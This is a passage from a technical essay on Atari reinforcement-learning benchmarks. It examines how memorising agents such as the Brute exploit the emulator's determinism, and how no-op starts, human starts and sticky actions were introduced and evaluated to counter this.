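NEAT's networks came to memorise because evolution selected for it. The Brute, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in a 2015 update of their benchmark paper, does nothing but memorise. Its designers relied on the ALE's reproducibility and on the fact that, in most Atari games, a single action rarely matters much but a sustained plan does.

Machado and colleagues later published the full algorithm. The Brute stores *histories*, where a history is the complete list of actions and observations since the start of the episode:

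$$h_t = a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_t, o_t$$

In a deterministic game, the actions determine the observations, so a history amounts to a list of moves. These histories form a tree with the start of the game as its root. Each action is a branch to a longer history, and each finished episode is a path from the root to a leaf. The Brute treats different histories as unrelated situations, even if they lead to the same screen.

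Learning which move to make after each exact history would work poorly for most tasks, because an agent would almost never meet the same history twice. The original ALE is deterministic, so an agent can return to any history by repeating the same moves, and it needs to try each move from there only once.

For each action $a$ at history $h$, the Brute stores the most points it knows it can still collect:

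$$\hat{q}(h, a) = r + \max_b \hat{q}(h', b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the action and $h'$ is the longer history that results. The discount factor is 1, so points scored later count in full. An action the Brute has never tried has value $-\infty$. After each episode, the program works backwards from the last move to the first and updates only the values along that path.

In a game with three moves, each either left or right, the Brute has no data in the first episode and plays at random. Suppose it goes left, left, right and earns 0, 10 and 0 points. Each move is worth the points it earned plus the value of the next move, so the last move is worth 0, the second is worth 10 + 0 = 10, and the first is worth 0 + 10 = 10.

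In the second episode, the agent repeats the first two moves and then happens to try left, which earns 30 points, so the last move is worth 30. The second move is now worth 10 plus the better of 30 and 0, which makes 40, and the first is worth 0 + 40 = 40.

In the third episode, it happens to start with right and earns 5 points. It has never been there before, so it plays the rest at random, going left and then right for no points. The first move to the right is worth 5. The tree now holds these values:

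| Moves so far | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 |
| Left | 40 | Untried |
| Left, left | 30 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | Untried |
| Right, left | Untried | 0 |

Unless it makes another random choice, the Brute plays left, left, left in the fourth episode and scores 40. It has tried three of the eight possible games. One of the other five might score 100, so 40 is only a lower bound on the best possible score, but the Brute can score 40 again in any later episode by replaying the same moves. DQN would need many small updates before it could reliably repeat one lucky episode.

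### How often the Brute leaves its best path

The Brute uses a version of the ε-greedy rule in which ε shrinks as it revisits a history. For a history that it has visited $n$ times, Machado and colleagues give the probability of a random action as

$$\epsilon(h) = \min\left\{\frac{0.05}{\log(n(h)+1)},\ 1\right\}$$

Their list of settings has a different formula, $0.005/\log(n+2)$, and the 2015 paper also prints the constant as 0.005. The tenfold difference in the constant matters a good deal, but whether the formula adds 1 or 2 inside the logarithm makes little difference after a few visits.

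When the Brute leaves its best path, it usually reaches histories it has never seen. All actions there have the value $-\infty$, so it chooses among them at random until the episode ends. The constant therefore controls how much of the stored game it replays before it starts choosing at random. If it has visited every history on the path a thousand times and the logarithm is natural, a constant of 0.05 produces a random action about once in 140 decisions, or every 12 seconds at 12 decisions a second. Lowering the constant to 0.005 reduces this to about once in 1,400 decisions, or roughly every two minutes.

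With the larger constant, 0.05, the Brute would spend most of its episodes looking for a better opening and would seldom reach the end of a five-minute script. The smaller constant fits its purpose better and appears in two of the three places, so 0.05 is probably the misprint. An agent rebuilt from the formula above may behave quite differently from the original.

### What "best learner" meant in 2015

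In the 2015 results, the Brute beat the "best learner" on 45 of 55 games and the best planning method on 11. These are three of its largest wins over the learners, with the agents behind the comparison scores in Bellemare and colleagues' original tables:

| Game | The Brute | "Best learner" | Agent behind that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,500 | 10.7 | Linear learner |
| Private Eye | 14,891 | 1,947 | Perturb, which does not learn |
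| Q*bert | 5,850 | 614 | Linear learner |

The linear learners estimate an action's value by adding up weights for simple features, such as whether a certain colour appears in a certain part of the screen. The best score by a learner on *Private Eye* was 684. Perturb is not a learner, and counting it as one understates the Brute's margin on that game.

The comparison does not include DQN's scores, so the figure of 45 out of 55 means only that memorising beat the linear methods of the first benchmark and a few agents that learn nothing. Machado and colleagues later described it as a win over "the best learning method at the time", which overstates the result, because HyperNEAT with objects had already scored 15,045 on *Private Eye* in Hausknecht and colleagues' study, slightly more than the Brute.

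On *Q\*bert*, the Brute scored 5,850, three times DQN's 2013 average of 1,952. But DQN reached 9,876 in Machado and colleagues' runs of 200 million frames, which used sticky actions. In those runs, DQN scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a later direct comparison without noise, the Brute beat DQN on two of five games.

The 11 wins over planning are in some ways more surprising, because a planning program can try out moves in the emulator before committing to one and the Brute cannot. However, the stronger of the two planners in the first benchmark looked at most 300 frames (five seconds) ahead. It scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 100 on *Private Eye*, where a player may have to do many things right before earning any points. The Brute keeps what it found in earlier episodes and can start each new attempt from the end of a long stored sequence. Looking ahead works much better where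 points come quickly, and the same planner scored 17,343 on *Q\*bert*.

### Deciding once every three seconds

Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) reported in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, presented at the same workshop as Hausknecht and Stone's work, that agents could do well while ignoring almost everything on the screen. They evolved networks on six games, skipping 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. An agent that skips 180 frames picks an action and holds it for three seconds before it looks at the screen again.

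| Game | Best number of skipped frames | Evolved network | DQN, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34 | 168 |
| Pong | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 581 |

Each score for the evolved networks is the best that any network reached in a single episode of a run, averaged over five runs. DQN's scores are averages over many episodes with random moves mixed in, so the evolved networks' wins on the last three games are less impressive than they look. The comparison between frame skips is fairer because it uses the same method throughout. The networks did better with longer frame skips on four of the six games. The exceptions, *Breakout* and *Pong*, need precise movements to meet the ball, and on *Breakout* the networks that skipped 180 frames always scored 0.

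Braylan and colleagues, who do not mention determinism, suggest that an agent that decides rarely can more easily link an action to its distant effects, and that holding actions for longer makes the population try a wider range of behaviour. In *Space Invaders*, where the lasers blink, an agent might also learn to commit to an action only when it can see them.

Machado and colleagues cite a study by Braylan and colleagues as showing that agents can reach top scores by memorising a good sequence of actions. The experiment does not establish this, because the networks still saw the screen at every decision and Braylan and colleagues did not test them with noise.

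The results do fit with memorising, though. Holding an action for three seconds without looking is much safer if the enemies always arrive on the same frame. Holding actions this long also makes a game far easier to memorise, because a five-minute game takes 100 decisions instead of 3,600.

Another advantage of skipping frames, according to Braylan and colleagues, is that it rules out tricks that depend on superhuman reflexes. In *Beam Rider*, for example, a HyperNEAT agent had learned to flick the joystick left and right fast enough to stay between two lanes, where nothing could hit it. A large frame skip would prevent this, but it would also leave fewer moves to memorise.

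*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also studies the benefit of looking less often. It starts from the finding that learning agents do substantially better on many Atari games when they ignore the frames between decisions, even when decisions are 180 frames apart.

### Whether DQN memorised its games

NEAT with noise and the Brute show that an agent could beat published learning scores on the ALE by memorising a sequence of actions. This does not prove that DQN got its scores the same way, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did.

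During training, DQN chose at least one action in ten at random. At that rate, the chance of making 100 decisions in a row, which takes less than seven seconds, without a random one is about one in 38,000. Long sequences almost never repeated exactly, so DQN had little opportunity to learn one. In the 2013 tests, it acted at random on one decision in 20, whereas random actions on one frame in 200 had been enough to ruin memorizing-NEAT's scores.

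DQN was also good at different games from the networks that saw only noise:

| Game | DQN, 2013 | NEAT with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 1,438 |
| Breakout | 168 | 5 |
| Enduro | 470 | 99 |
| Pong | 20 | −16 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 1,275 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 860 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 1,138 |

DQN beat the human expert on three games, *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*, and the noise networks scored far below that expert on all three. A perfect sequence of moves also exists for *Pong*, but 15,000 episodes of evolution did not find one. A high score on these games is therefore some evidence that an agent responds to what is on the screen. A high score on *Space Invaders* or *Video Pinball* is not, because networks that received noise instead of the screen also scored well. They scored nearly twice as much as DQN on *Space Invaders*, and 426,194 on *Video Pinball*, compared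 with 309,942 for Double DQN.

Random actions do not rule out the possibility that DQN memorized its opening moves. In 2013, every episode began in the same state, and only one decision in 20 was random, so nearly half of all test episodes had no random action in the first second. DQN saw the same opening screens thousands of times, and any fixed responses it learned to them would fail if the game began in a different state.

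## Random starting positions, 2015 to 2017

A stored list of moves works only if the game begins in the state it was recorded from. The first common fix therefore changed how each test game began and left the rest of the emulator unchanged. DeepMind used two versions of this fix in 2015. With *no-op starts*, the game runs through a random number of "do nothing" actions before the agent takes control. With *human starts*, the agent takes over partway through a game that a person was playing.

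### Up to thirty idle actions

DeepMind tested the *Nature* version of DQN on 30 episodes of each game, with up to 30 idle actions at the start of each episode. This delay lasts at most half a second if each idle action takes one frame, or two seconds if the agent's frame skip of 4 also applies to idle actions. Hausknecht and Stone's delays had lasted up to eight seconds.

Even a one-frame delay can ruin a single stored action sequence. But a delay of 0 to 30 actions gives at most 31 starting states, and the game is still deterministic after that. An agent that can tell these states apart needs at most 31 stored sequences. In *Space Invaders*, for example, it could infer the length of the delay from the invaders' position.

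DQN's network is large enough to store the sequences. The moves of 31 complete five-minute games take up about 87 kB, while the network's roughly 1.5 million parameters take up 6 MB at the usual four bytes each.

In some games, the screen may look the same after different delays even though a hidden random-number register has changed. The agent then cannot know which script to follow until it sees the first "random" event. In other games, the delay makes no difference and one script is enough. Machado and colleagues give *Freeway* as an example.

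*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) describes adding up to 30 idle actions to the start of training episodes as well as test episodes, so no starting position in the test was new to the agent. If all 31 delays, from 0 to 30 actions, are equally likely, a test of 30 episodes covers about 19 of them on average.

There are so few starts that all of them can be checked. Giacobbe and Kroening played out every game that the random start could produce for a trained agent. They checked five agents, including DQN and Rainbow, against 43 safety rules, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. All five agents broke 24 of the rules.

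In the 2015 tests, DQN's random moves were a bigger obstacle to replaying a script than the idle actions. DQN made one decision in 20 at random, or about 225 in a full five-minute game. In later tests, van Hasselt and colleagues' Pop-Art agent made one in 100 at random, a tuned version of Double DQN made one in 1,000 (four or five in five minutes), and Rainbow made none. Rainbow relied instead on random noise inside its network, which the network can learn to ignore. As the random moves disappeared, preventing memorised play depended increasingly on the 31 starts.

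### A hundred positions from a professional's game

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced human starts together with Gorila (General Reinforcement Learning Architecture), a system for training an agent on many machines at once, which they used to run DQN. One hundred copies of the agent each played their own copy of the game, stored their experience in their own replay memory, and used it to calculate changes to the network's weights. They sent these changes to a group of central machines, which updated a shared network and sent back the new weights. Gorila used 130 machines in total, according to *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It trained for up to six days per game, compared with 12 to 14 days for DQN on a single graphics processor.

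Nair and colleagues wanted to test how well an agent copes with states it may not have trained on, which they considered especially important on Atari because the emulator is deterministic. For each game, they randomly picked 100 starting positions from a professional player's play. The agent played on from each position until the game ended or reached 30 minutes, including the time the professional had already played. Only points the agent earned counted towards its score.

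The emulator is still deterministic after each of these starts, so 100 stored sequences would be enough to exploit it. Machado and colleagues list this as a drawback of both rules, and say that methods like the Brute still perform well under them. For human starts, this is true only if the agent can also train from the 100 positions. If researchers use the positions only for testing, as Nair and colleagues did, the Brute has no stored history for them and has to play at random. Human starts are therefore a much stronger check than no-op starts if the positions are kept out of training. They may still miss some memorised play, since a game could, for example, return to a standard layout after a lost life and put the agent back in a state it knows.

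With human starts, scores from different starting states are also not comparable. A game of *Pong* ends when one side reaches 21 points, so if the person had already scored five, the agent can score at most 16 more. Machado and colleagues point out this problem and note that it may be difficult to choose meaningful positions without introducing the researchers' own bias.

### Scores under the two rules

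Other DeepMind researchers soon adopted human starts. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) used them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, which introduced Double DQN, because an agent with only one starting point could learn to remember sequences of actions without much need to generalise. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) raises the same concern about no-op starts. It introduced a network that separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action improves on it. Rainbow combines this network and Double DQN with four other improvements to DQN.

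These are the median human-normalised scores:

| Agent | Games | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, original scores | 49 | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 49 | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN, DQN's settings | 49 | 114.7% | 88.4% |
| DQN, scores in the dueling paper | 57 | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| Double DQN, tuned | 57 | 117.8% | 110.9% |
| Rainbow | 57 | 223% | 153% |

Agents tested on 49 games played no-op episodes of at most five minutes and human-start episodes of at most 30 minutes. Agents tested on 57 games had a 30-minute limit for both.

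Every median is lower with human starts. Hessel and colleagues say that the difference between the two rules "indicates the extent to which the agent has over-fit to its own trajectories". By this measure, Rainbow would be the most over-fit, with a drop of 70 percentage points. The drop is large partly because Rainbow's median was higher to begin with, but Rainbow also lost a larger share of its median than DQN did in the dueling paper, 31% compared with 13%.

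van Hasselt and colleagues used human starts to argue the opposite about Double DQN. They took its good scores as a sign that its solutions "do not exploit the determinism of the environments". Both conclusions assume that a drop in score measures memorising, but the scores on individual games show that several other things affect it.

### One game can decide the median

With 57 games, the median is the 29th-highest score, which for the tuned Double DQN is its *Pong* score under both starting rules. The agent won *Pong* by an average of 20.9 points with no-op starts and 19.1 with human starts, and the fall in its median from 117.8% to 110.9% is the fall in its score on this one game.

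*Pong* is also the game in which a late start can put the full score out of reach. Random play lost by 20.7 points from the beginning and by only 18.0 from the human starts, which suggests that fewer points were left to play for. The small drop in the tuned agent's median is therefore almost no evidence for or against memorising.

The mean instead rose from 307% with no-op starts to 333% with human starts, largely because the agent's score on *Atlantis* tripled from 106,056 to 319,688.

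A small change in the median can also hide large losses. On *Amidar*, the tuned Double DQN fell from 104% to 10%.

### Less time and a different human

In many games, a late start leaves less time to score. In the dueling paper, the human reference score is lower with human starts in 47 of the 57 games. Human-normalised scores can correct for this when the agent and the human player lose about the same share of their points. In *Freeway*, DQN's score fell from 30.8 to 26.9 and the human score fell from 29.6 to 25.6, so DQN stayed at about 105% of human performance.

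In other games, the human reference creates a drop that isn't there in the game points:

| Game | Rule | DQN's score | Human's score | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider (original scores) | No-op starts | 6,846 | 5,775 | 120% |
| | Human starts | 8,672 | 14,961 | 57% |
| Fishing Derby (dueling paper) | No-op starts | −4.9 | −38.7 | 164% |
| | Human starts | −1.6 | 5.1 | 92% |

DQN scored more points from the human starts in both games, but its percentage fell sharply because the person's score rose much more. On *Beam Rider*, the longer episodes probably explain much of the increase for both DQN and the person. On *Video Pinball*, the person scored less than random play from the human starts, so the usual formula no longer gives a meaningful percentage.

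However, most of DQN's original drop from 93.5% to 47.5% came from lower game scores rather than from these changes of reference. When its scores from human starts are normalized using the human and random scores from no-op starts, its median is still only about 52%. DQN earned far fewer points on many games, even though it had up to 30 minutes to play instead of five.

### Two sets of scores for DQN

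The dueling paper's own DQN scores, given under both rules, are the best reason to doubt that this large drop is typical of DQN. On the 49 games of the original test, their median is about 85% with no-op starts and 79% with human starts, a drop of 6 percentage points instead of 46. The medians reported in the paper are lower because they cover eight more games.

The difference is extreme on some games:

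| Game | Original, no-op | Original, human starts | Dueling paper, no-op | Dueling paper, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 70% | −1% | 50% | 41% |
| Wizard of Wor | 67% | −15% | 51% | 21% |
| Zaxxon | 54% | 4% | 58% | 49% |
| Road Runner | 233% | 136% | 505% | 524% |

In the original results, DQN did worse than random play on *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor* from human starts, which are positions taken from a person's play. In the dueling paper, DQN kept most of its score on *Asterix* from human starts and did slightly better from them on *Road Runner*. The scores for human and random play from human starts are almost all identical in both sets of results, so the researchers presumably used the same 100 positions. If so, the difference must come from the trained networks or how they were run.

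This also weakens Nair and colleagues' claim that Gorila was especially good at generalising to unfamiliar states. They based it on Gorila beating DQN on 31 of 49 games with no-op starts and on 41 with human starts, and suggested the reason was that its 100 parallel players had seen more of each game. But Gorila's median of 78% from human starts is no better than the 79% that DQN reached on the same games in the dueling paper. Gorila's apparent advantage may have come from being compared with DQN networks that generalised unusually badly.

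Double DQN's scores also varied widely. With DQN's settings, it scored 111% on *Wizard of Wor* from no-op starts but −17%, worse than random play, from human starts. This seems to contradict the claim that its solutions generalised well, at least on that game. The tuned version scored 144% from the same human starts.

The tuning reduced the final rate of random moves in training from one in ten to one in a hundred, which should make it easier to memorise exact sequences. Yet the median score from human starts on the original 49 games rose from 88.4% to 116.7%. The tuning also changed other settings, including how often the target network was updated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. It does show that low scores from human starts can rise substantially without any change meant to make memorising harder.

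### Unfamiliar positions

Even a real loss of points does not prove that an agent was replaying moves. An agent learns from the situations its own play leads to, and a human professional may reach different ones. If an agent has always cleared the left side of a maze first, it may play badly when it starts in a maze with only the right side cleared. The same could happen in a game full of random events, where no stored sequence of moves would work.

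*Amidar* shows the difficulty. The player moves around a grid to fill in its boxes while avoiding enemies. These are the scores of the five agents in the dueling paper, where "prioritised" means that the agent learns more often from records that gave it large errors:

| Player | No-op starts | Human starts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,720 | 1,540 | −10% |
| DQN | 978 | 178 | −82% |
| Double DQN, tuned | 1,793 | 169 | −91% |
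| Dueling network | 2,355 | 173 | −93% |
| Prioritised Double DQN | 1,839 | 129 | −93% |
| Prioritised dueling network | 2,297 | 238 | −90% |

This is some of the strongest evidence in these results that agents depended on familiar starts. Every agent lost at least four-fifths of its points, although the human reference hardly changed and the time limit was the same. The agents may have learned a fixed route that works only if the enemies are in the expected places. They may equally have learned to react to enemies, but only on the partly filled grids that their own routes produced. The scores fit both explanations, but only the first requires determinism.

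The same problem applies to Rainbow's 70-point drop. Rainbow played without deliberately random moves, so it could rely more on exact sequences than DQN could. But the human starts also put it in unfamiliar positions, and on some games they greatly changed the human reference score. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, that score was 6,952 with no-op starts and 15,375 with human starts, which would have cut Rainbow's percentage by more than half even if it had earned the same number of points.

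Hessel and colleagues tested each agent after every million steps of training and kept the best version for the final test, which may have widened the gap further. If the periodic tests used no-op starts, as the training did, they favoured versions that happened to do well from those starts.

The published medians therefore do not show what percentage of Rainbow's or DQN's score came from determinism. The gap is not an upper limit either, because an agent could memorise the opening from a normal start and still play well from a position a person had reached. It could also return to a memorised state later in the game.

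To isolate the effect of determinism, a test would keep the familiar start and make only the rest of the game unpredictable. Machado and colleagues used sticky actions to train and test DQN this way on five games, and its scores barely changed.

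## Sticky actions, 2015 to 2018

Sticky actions introduce small timing errors throughout a game, whereas a random start varies only the opening. On each frame, the emulator either performs the action the agent has just chosen or repeats the action it performed on the previous frame. Hausknecht and Stone tested nearly the same kind of noise on their two NEAT agents in 2015.

The rule was in the ALE before its designers published any results for it. Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare (2017) say in the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* that it has been on by default since version 0.5.0. They wanted to separate "trajectory optimization", the search for a good sequence of moves in one fixed game, from "robust controller optimization", the search for a player that copes with small disturbances. Machado and colleagues argued for the rule in full in their 2017 preprint, which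 was published in a journal in 2018.

### A draw on every frame

Machado and colleagues wanted noise that met three requirements:

- The action the emulator performs should depend only on the agent's current choice and on the action the emulator performed just before.
- The games should not become harder, in the sense that algorithms which do not rely on determinism should score as well as before.
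- The noise should be easy to add to the ALE without changing the Stella emulator inside it.

Their rule is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1 - \varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent chooses on frame $t$, $A_t$ is the action the emulator executes, and ς is the stickiness, for which the paper recommends 0.25. The paper writes the previous action with a lowercase $a$, which could mean the agent's previous choice. On that reading, an action the agent kept choosing could never be delayed by more than one frame. The Farama Foundation's documentation resolves the ambiguity by specifying "the previously executed action".

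Suppose that an agent with a frame skip of 4 has been moving right and now chooses to fire. One possible outcome is this:

| Frame | Agent's choice | Draw | Action performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire | Repeat | Right |
| 2 | Fire | Repeat | Right |
| 3 | Fire | Obey | Fire |
| 4 | Fire | Either | Fire |

The emulator makes a new random draw on each frame, including the frames between the agent's decisions. Once the agent's chosen action has been executed, repeating the last action has the same effect as following the agent's choice, so the noise has no further effect until the agent chooses a different action.

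The old action runs for exactly $k$ extra frames if the draw comes out as "repeat" $k$ times and then as "obey", which has probability

$$P(k) = \varsigma^k (1 - \varsigma)$$

The 2017 preprint has the two terms the wrong way round, as $(1-\varsigma)^k \varsigma$. With ς = 0.25, that would make a new action arrive on time only a quarter of the time, which contradicts the rule itself. The 2018 version has the correct formula. It gives these delays:

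| Delay | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 frame | 18.75% |
| 2 frames | 4.69% |
| 3 frames | 1.17% |
| 4 frames or more | 0.39% |

The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame, which is less than 6 milliseconds. An agent with a frame skip of 4 chooses an action every four frames, so the emulator misses a new action entirely with probability 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256. Even an agent that changed its action at every decision, 15 times a second, would lose an action only about every 17 seconds. With a frame skip of 5, the probability of a miss is 1 in 1,024.

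According to the manual by Machado and colleagues, 0.25 was the highest stickiness at which people testing the games noticed no lag in the controls. The manual gives no details of the test, but the result is plausible for delays this short.

These delays are much worse for a stored script. Each time the script changes action, the change has a 75% chance of landing on the planned frame, so the probability that $n$ changes all land on time is $0.75^n$. This is 5.6% for 10 changes and about 3 in 10 trillion for 100. A script that changes action twice a second makes 10 changes in five seconds and 100 in 50 seconds. With random starts, a memorising agent had at most a hundred or so games to learn, but with sticky actions it will practically never see the same minute of play twice.

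This is the chance that the stored game recurs exactly, but a script can sometimes earn the same points without an exact repeat. A shot at a slow target may still hit if fired one frame late. The Const agent from the first benchmark, which never changes its action, would still get its 21 points on *Freeway*.

### Repeating a whole decision

Several libraries provide sticky actions as a "wrapper", a layer of code between the agent and the game. Gymnasium, a library that gives many learning tasks a common interface, has one called StickyAction. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* describes it as repeating the action for a call to `step`, the function an agent uses to send its decision. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* contains a similar wrapper. Both source files cite the paper by Machado and colleagues.

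If one step is one frame, these wrappers follow the ALE's rule. If the frame skip sits underneath the wrapper, one step covers several frames and the old action continues for all of them:

| With ς = 0.25 and a frame skip of 4 | One draw per frame | One draw per decision |
|---|---|---|
| New action arrives late | 25% | 25% |
| New action misses all four frames | 0.39% | 25% |
| Average delay, if the agent keeps choosing it | ⅓ frame | 1⅓ frames |

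The two versions disrupt a script equally, since each change of action has a 75% chance of taking effect on time in both. But drawing once per decision is much worse than drawing once per frame for an agent that reacts to the screen, because the agent loses whole decisions 64 times as often and has to wait until the next decision to correct a mistake. Two papers can therefore both report "sticky actions with probability 0.25" and have used quite different noise.

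A later version of the Gymnasium wrapper can also repeat the previous action for several steps at a time, according to the Farama Foundation's change log. This option makes the wrapper more like a random delay, which Machado and colleagues had considered and rejected.

Sticky actions can be on or off depending on which version of a game the researcher loads. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives the repeat probability as 25% in the environments labelled v0 and v5, and 0% in those labelled v4.

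### The experiment on five games

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute, DQN and a linear learner, Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, on the five games that the first benchmark had used for tuning. The linear learner finds single-colour patches on the screen and adds up weights for the relative positions of pairs of patches, including how those positions change over time. Its designers had shown in 2016 that it could match DQN on many games.

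Each agent trained for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play, once with ς = 0 and once with ς = 0.25. All three used a frame skip of 5, a limit of five minutes per episode and the full set of 18 actions, and they received no signal when they lost a life. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, with no separate test. The researchers repeated the training 24 times for the Brute and the linear learner, but only five times for DQN, which needed graphics processors and more computing resources.

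| Game | Brute, ς = 0 | Brute, ς = 0.25 | Linear, ς = 0 | Linear, ς = 0.25 | DQN, ς = 0 | DQN, ς = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

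With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score on *Asterix* and about 90% on *Space Invaders*. Even after 50 million frames of practice, its scores were close to those of the Random agent in the first benchmark, which got 288 on *Asterix* and 156 on *Space Invaders*.

This happened even though Machado and colleagues had adapted the Brute to handle randomness. Their version counts how often each action leads to each result and uses those frequencies to estimate the action's value. But the Brute stores every history separately, so each late action starts a new branch of its tree. The probability of reaching any one history shrinks exponentially with its length, and the program soon reaches a branch it has never visited, where it can only play at random.

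Even without noise, DQN and the linear learner both outscored the Brute on *Beam Rider*, *Freeway* and *Seaquest*. The Brute scored 1.1 points on *Freeway*, where holding one button scores 21. It has to find a good sequence by chance before it can store it, and random moves almost never get the chicken across the road. The evidence that sticky actions expose a successful memoriser therefore comes mainly from *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, the two games on which the Brute had been ahead.

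### How steady DQN was

DQN's scores changed by −11%, −3%, −2%, +2% and +2%. The result on *Space Invaders* is the most informative, because networks that received only noise had also scored well on that game. DQN did as well on it with sticky actions, which made memorising an exact sequence useless. The spread between the five runs gives a rough 95% interval for the effect of sticky actions, from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 9%.

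For *Asterix*, the same calculation gives a range from a loss of about 26% to a gain of about 4%, so five runs are too few to show whether DQN's drop in score from 3,501 to 3,123 was real.

The linear learner's scores fell by 18% on *Asterix*, 19% on *Space Invaders*, 12% on *Beam Rider* and 10% on *Seaquest*. With 24 runs, the first two losses are much too large to be chance. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially. That is fair in comparison with a loss of 95%, but a researcher would probably call a 19% improvement substantial. Either the linear learner had benefited somewhat from exact repetition, or the games had become somewhat harder for an agent that reacts to the screen, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

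DQN and the linear learner had some noise even in the "deterministic" condition, because both chose 1% of their actions at random, or about 36 actions in a full five-minute game. Neither agent could have replayed an entire game with ς = 0, so the experiment compares a little noise with much more noise.

The noise was also present throughout training. Hausknecht and Stone had disturbed agents that were already trained, which shows what those particular agents depended on. The 2017 experiment trained new agents under each condition, so it shows how well each method can learn without exact repetition. A DQN network trained in the deterministic ALE may have memorised an opening simply because it worked, but the results on the five games show that DQN did not need such tricks to get about the same score. This result is more useful than Hausknecht and Stone's for judging the algorithm, but less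 useful for explaining how a particular network from 2015 scored its points.

### *Q\*bert* and the other kinds of noise

Machado and colleagues use *Q\*bert* to explain why the type of noise the emulator adds matters. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and a wrong hop at the edge takes the character off the pyramid and costs a life.

Suppose the character hops diagonally down to a cube on the edge. If the agent is still pressing the same direction when the character lands, the character hops again and falls. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to "do nothing" while the character is in the air. If it switches four frames before landing, the old action is still in force at landing only once in 256 times.

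With a *random delay*, the old action continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent does in the meantime. If the delay is eight frames, switching actions four frames before landing does not help. Sticky actions can also delay a switch by eight frames, but each additional frame is a separate random draw, so long delays are very rare. The agent can also replace its request at any decision, and the emulator never executes a skipped request later.

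Another option is *uniform random noise*, in which the emulator sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random legal one. This resembles the ε-greedy exploration that most agents already use. But at the edge of the pyramid, the random action may make the agent hop off and die, even if it has been standing still for several seconds. Sticky actions can only repeat an action the agent chose, so an agent that keeps choosing to do nothing is safe.

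*Random frame skips* come closest to sticky actions. OpenAI's Gym, the library from which Gymnasium descends, made each action last for a random number of frames between two limits. If the possible lengths are 2, 3 and 4 frames, ten decisions in a row keep their planned lengths only once in 59,049 times, so this breaks up a script very effectively. Machado and colleagues had other complaints:

- The agent has to use frame skipping, and it can't react to anything that happens while an action lasts.
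- A new action always takes effect immediately, so the agent has perfect reactions.
- The discount factor becomes random. With γ = 0.99 per decision, a point that is 60 frames away counts for 0.74 of an immediate one if every action lasts 2 frames, and for 0.86 if every action lasts 4.

In an *asynchronous* environment, the game keeps running while the agent chooses its next action. Robots and the research versions of *Minecraft* and *StarCraft* work this way. Small differences in computing and communication time make every game different, which discourages memorising without any artificial rule. But the results depend on the computer, so other people cannot reproduce them exactly, and on a fast enough machine the delays disappear and the game is deterministic again.

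Unlike these alternatives, random starts leave the agent in full control of its actions. Machado and colleagues accept this as an advantage, but warn that an agent may then use a perfectly timed sequence of actions to exploit a bug in a game.

### The other recommendations

The paper also tries to standardise the rest of the evaluation protocol, because scores measured under different rules were ending up side by side in the same tables. Besides using sticky actions and ending episodes only when the game is over, Machado and colleagues recommend that researchers:

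- choose an algorithm's settings on a few training games and then test it on the others;
- measure training in frames, including the skipped ones, instead of in episodes, because a good player's episodes last longer and would give it more practice;
- report the average score over the last episodes of training, and do so at several points along the way.

The recommendation about training scores replaces the common practice of testing an agent regularly and reporting its best version. On *Centipede*, the linear learner averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames but only 1,189 after 200 million. Reporting only its best version would have hidden this drop. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates an agent's performance, unless researchers test the chosen version again.

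In their own tests, Machado and colleagues gave agents all 18 actions instead of only those that have an effect in a given game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* does the same and uses a stickiness of 0.25 throughout. Its practical reason for avoiding the smaller sets is that, for some games, they differ between versions of the standard Atari library, which had caused trouble for people trying to reproduce a result on *Breakout*.

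Because of these other changes, a score from the new benchmark can differ from an older one for several reasons at once. None of the changes prevents an agent from memorising.

### Do sticky actions make games harder?

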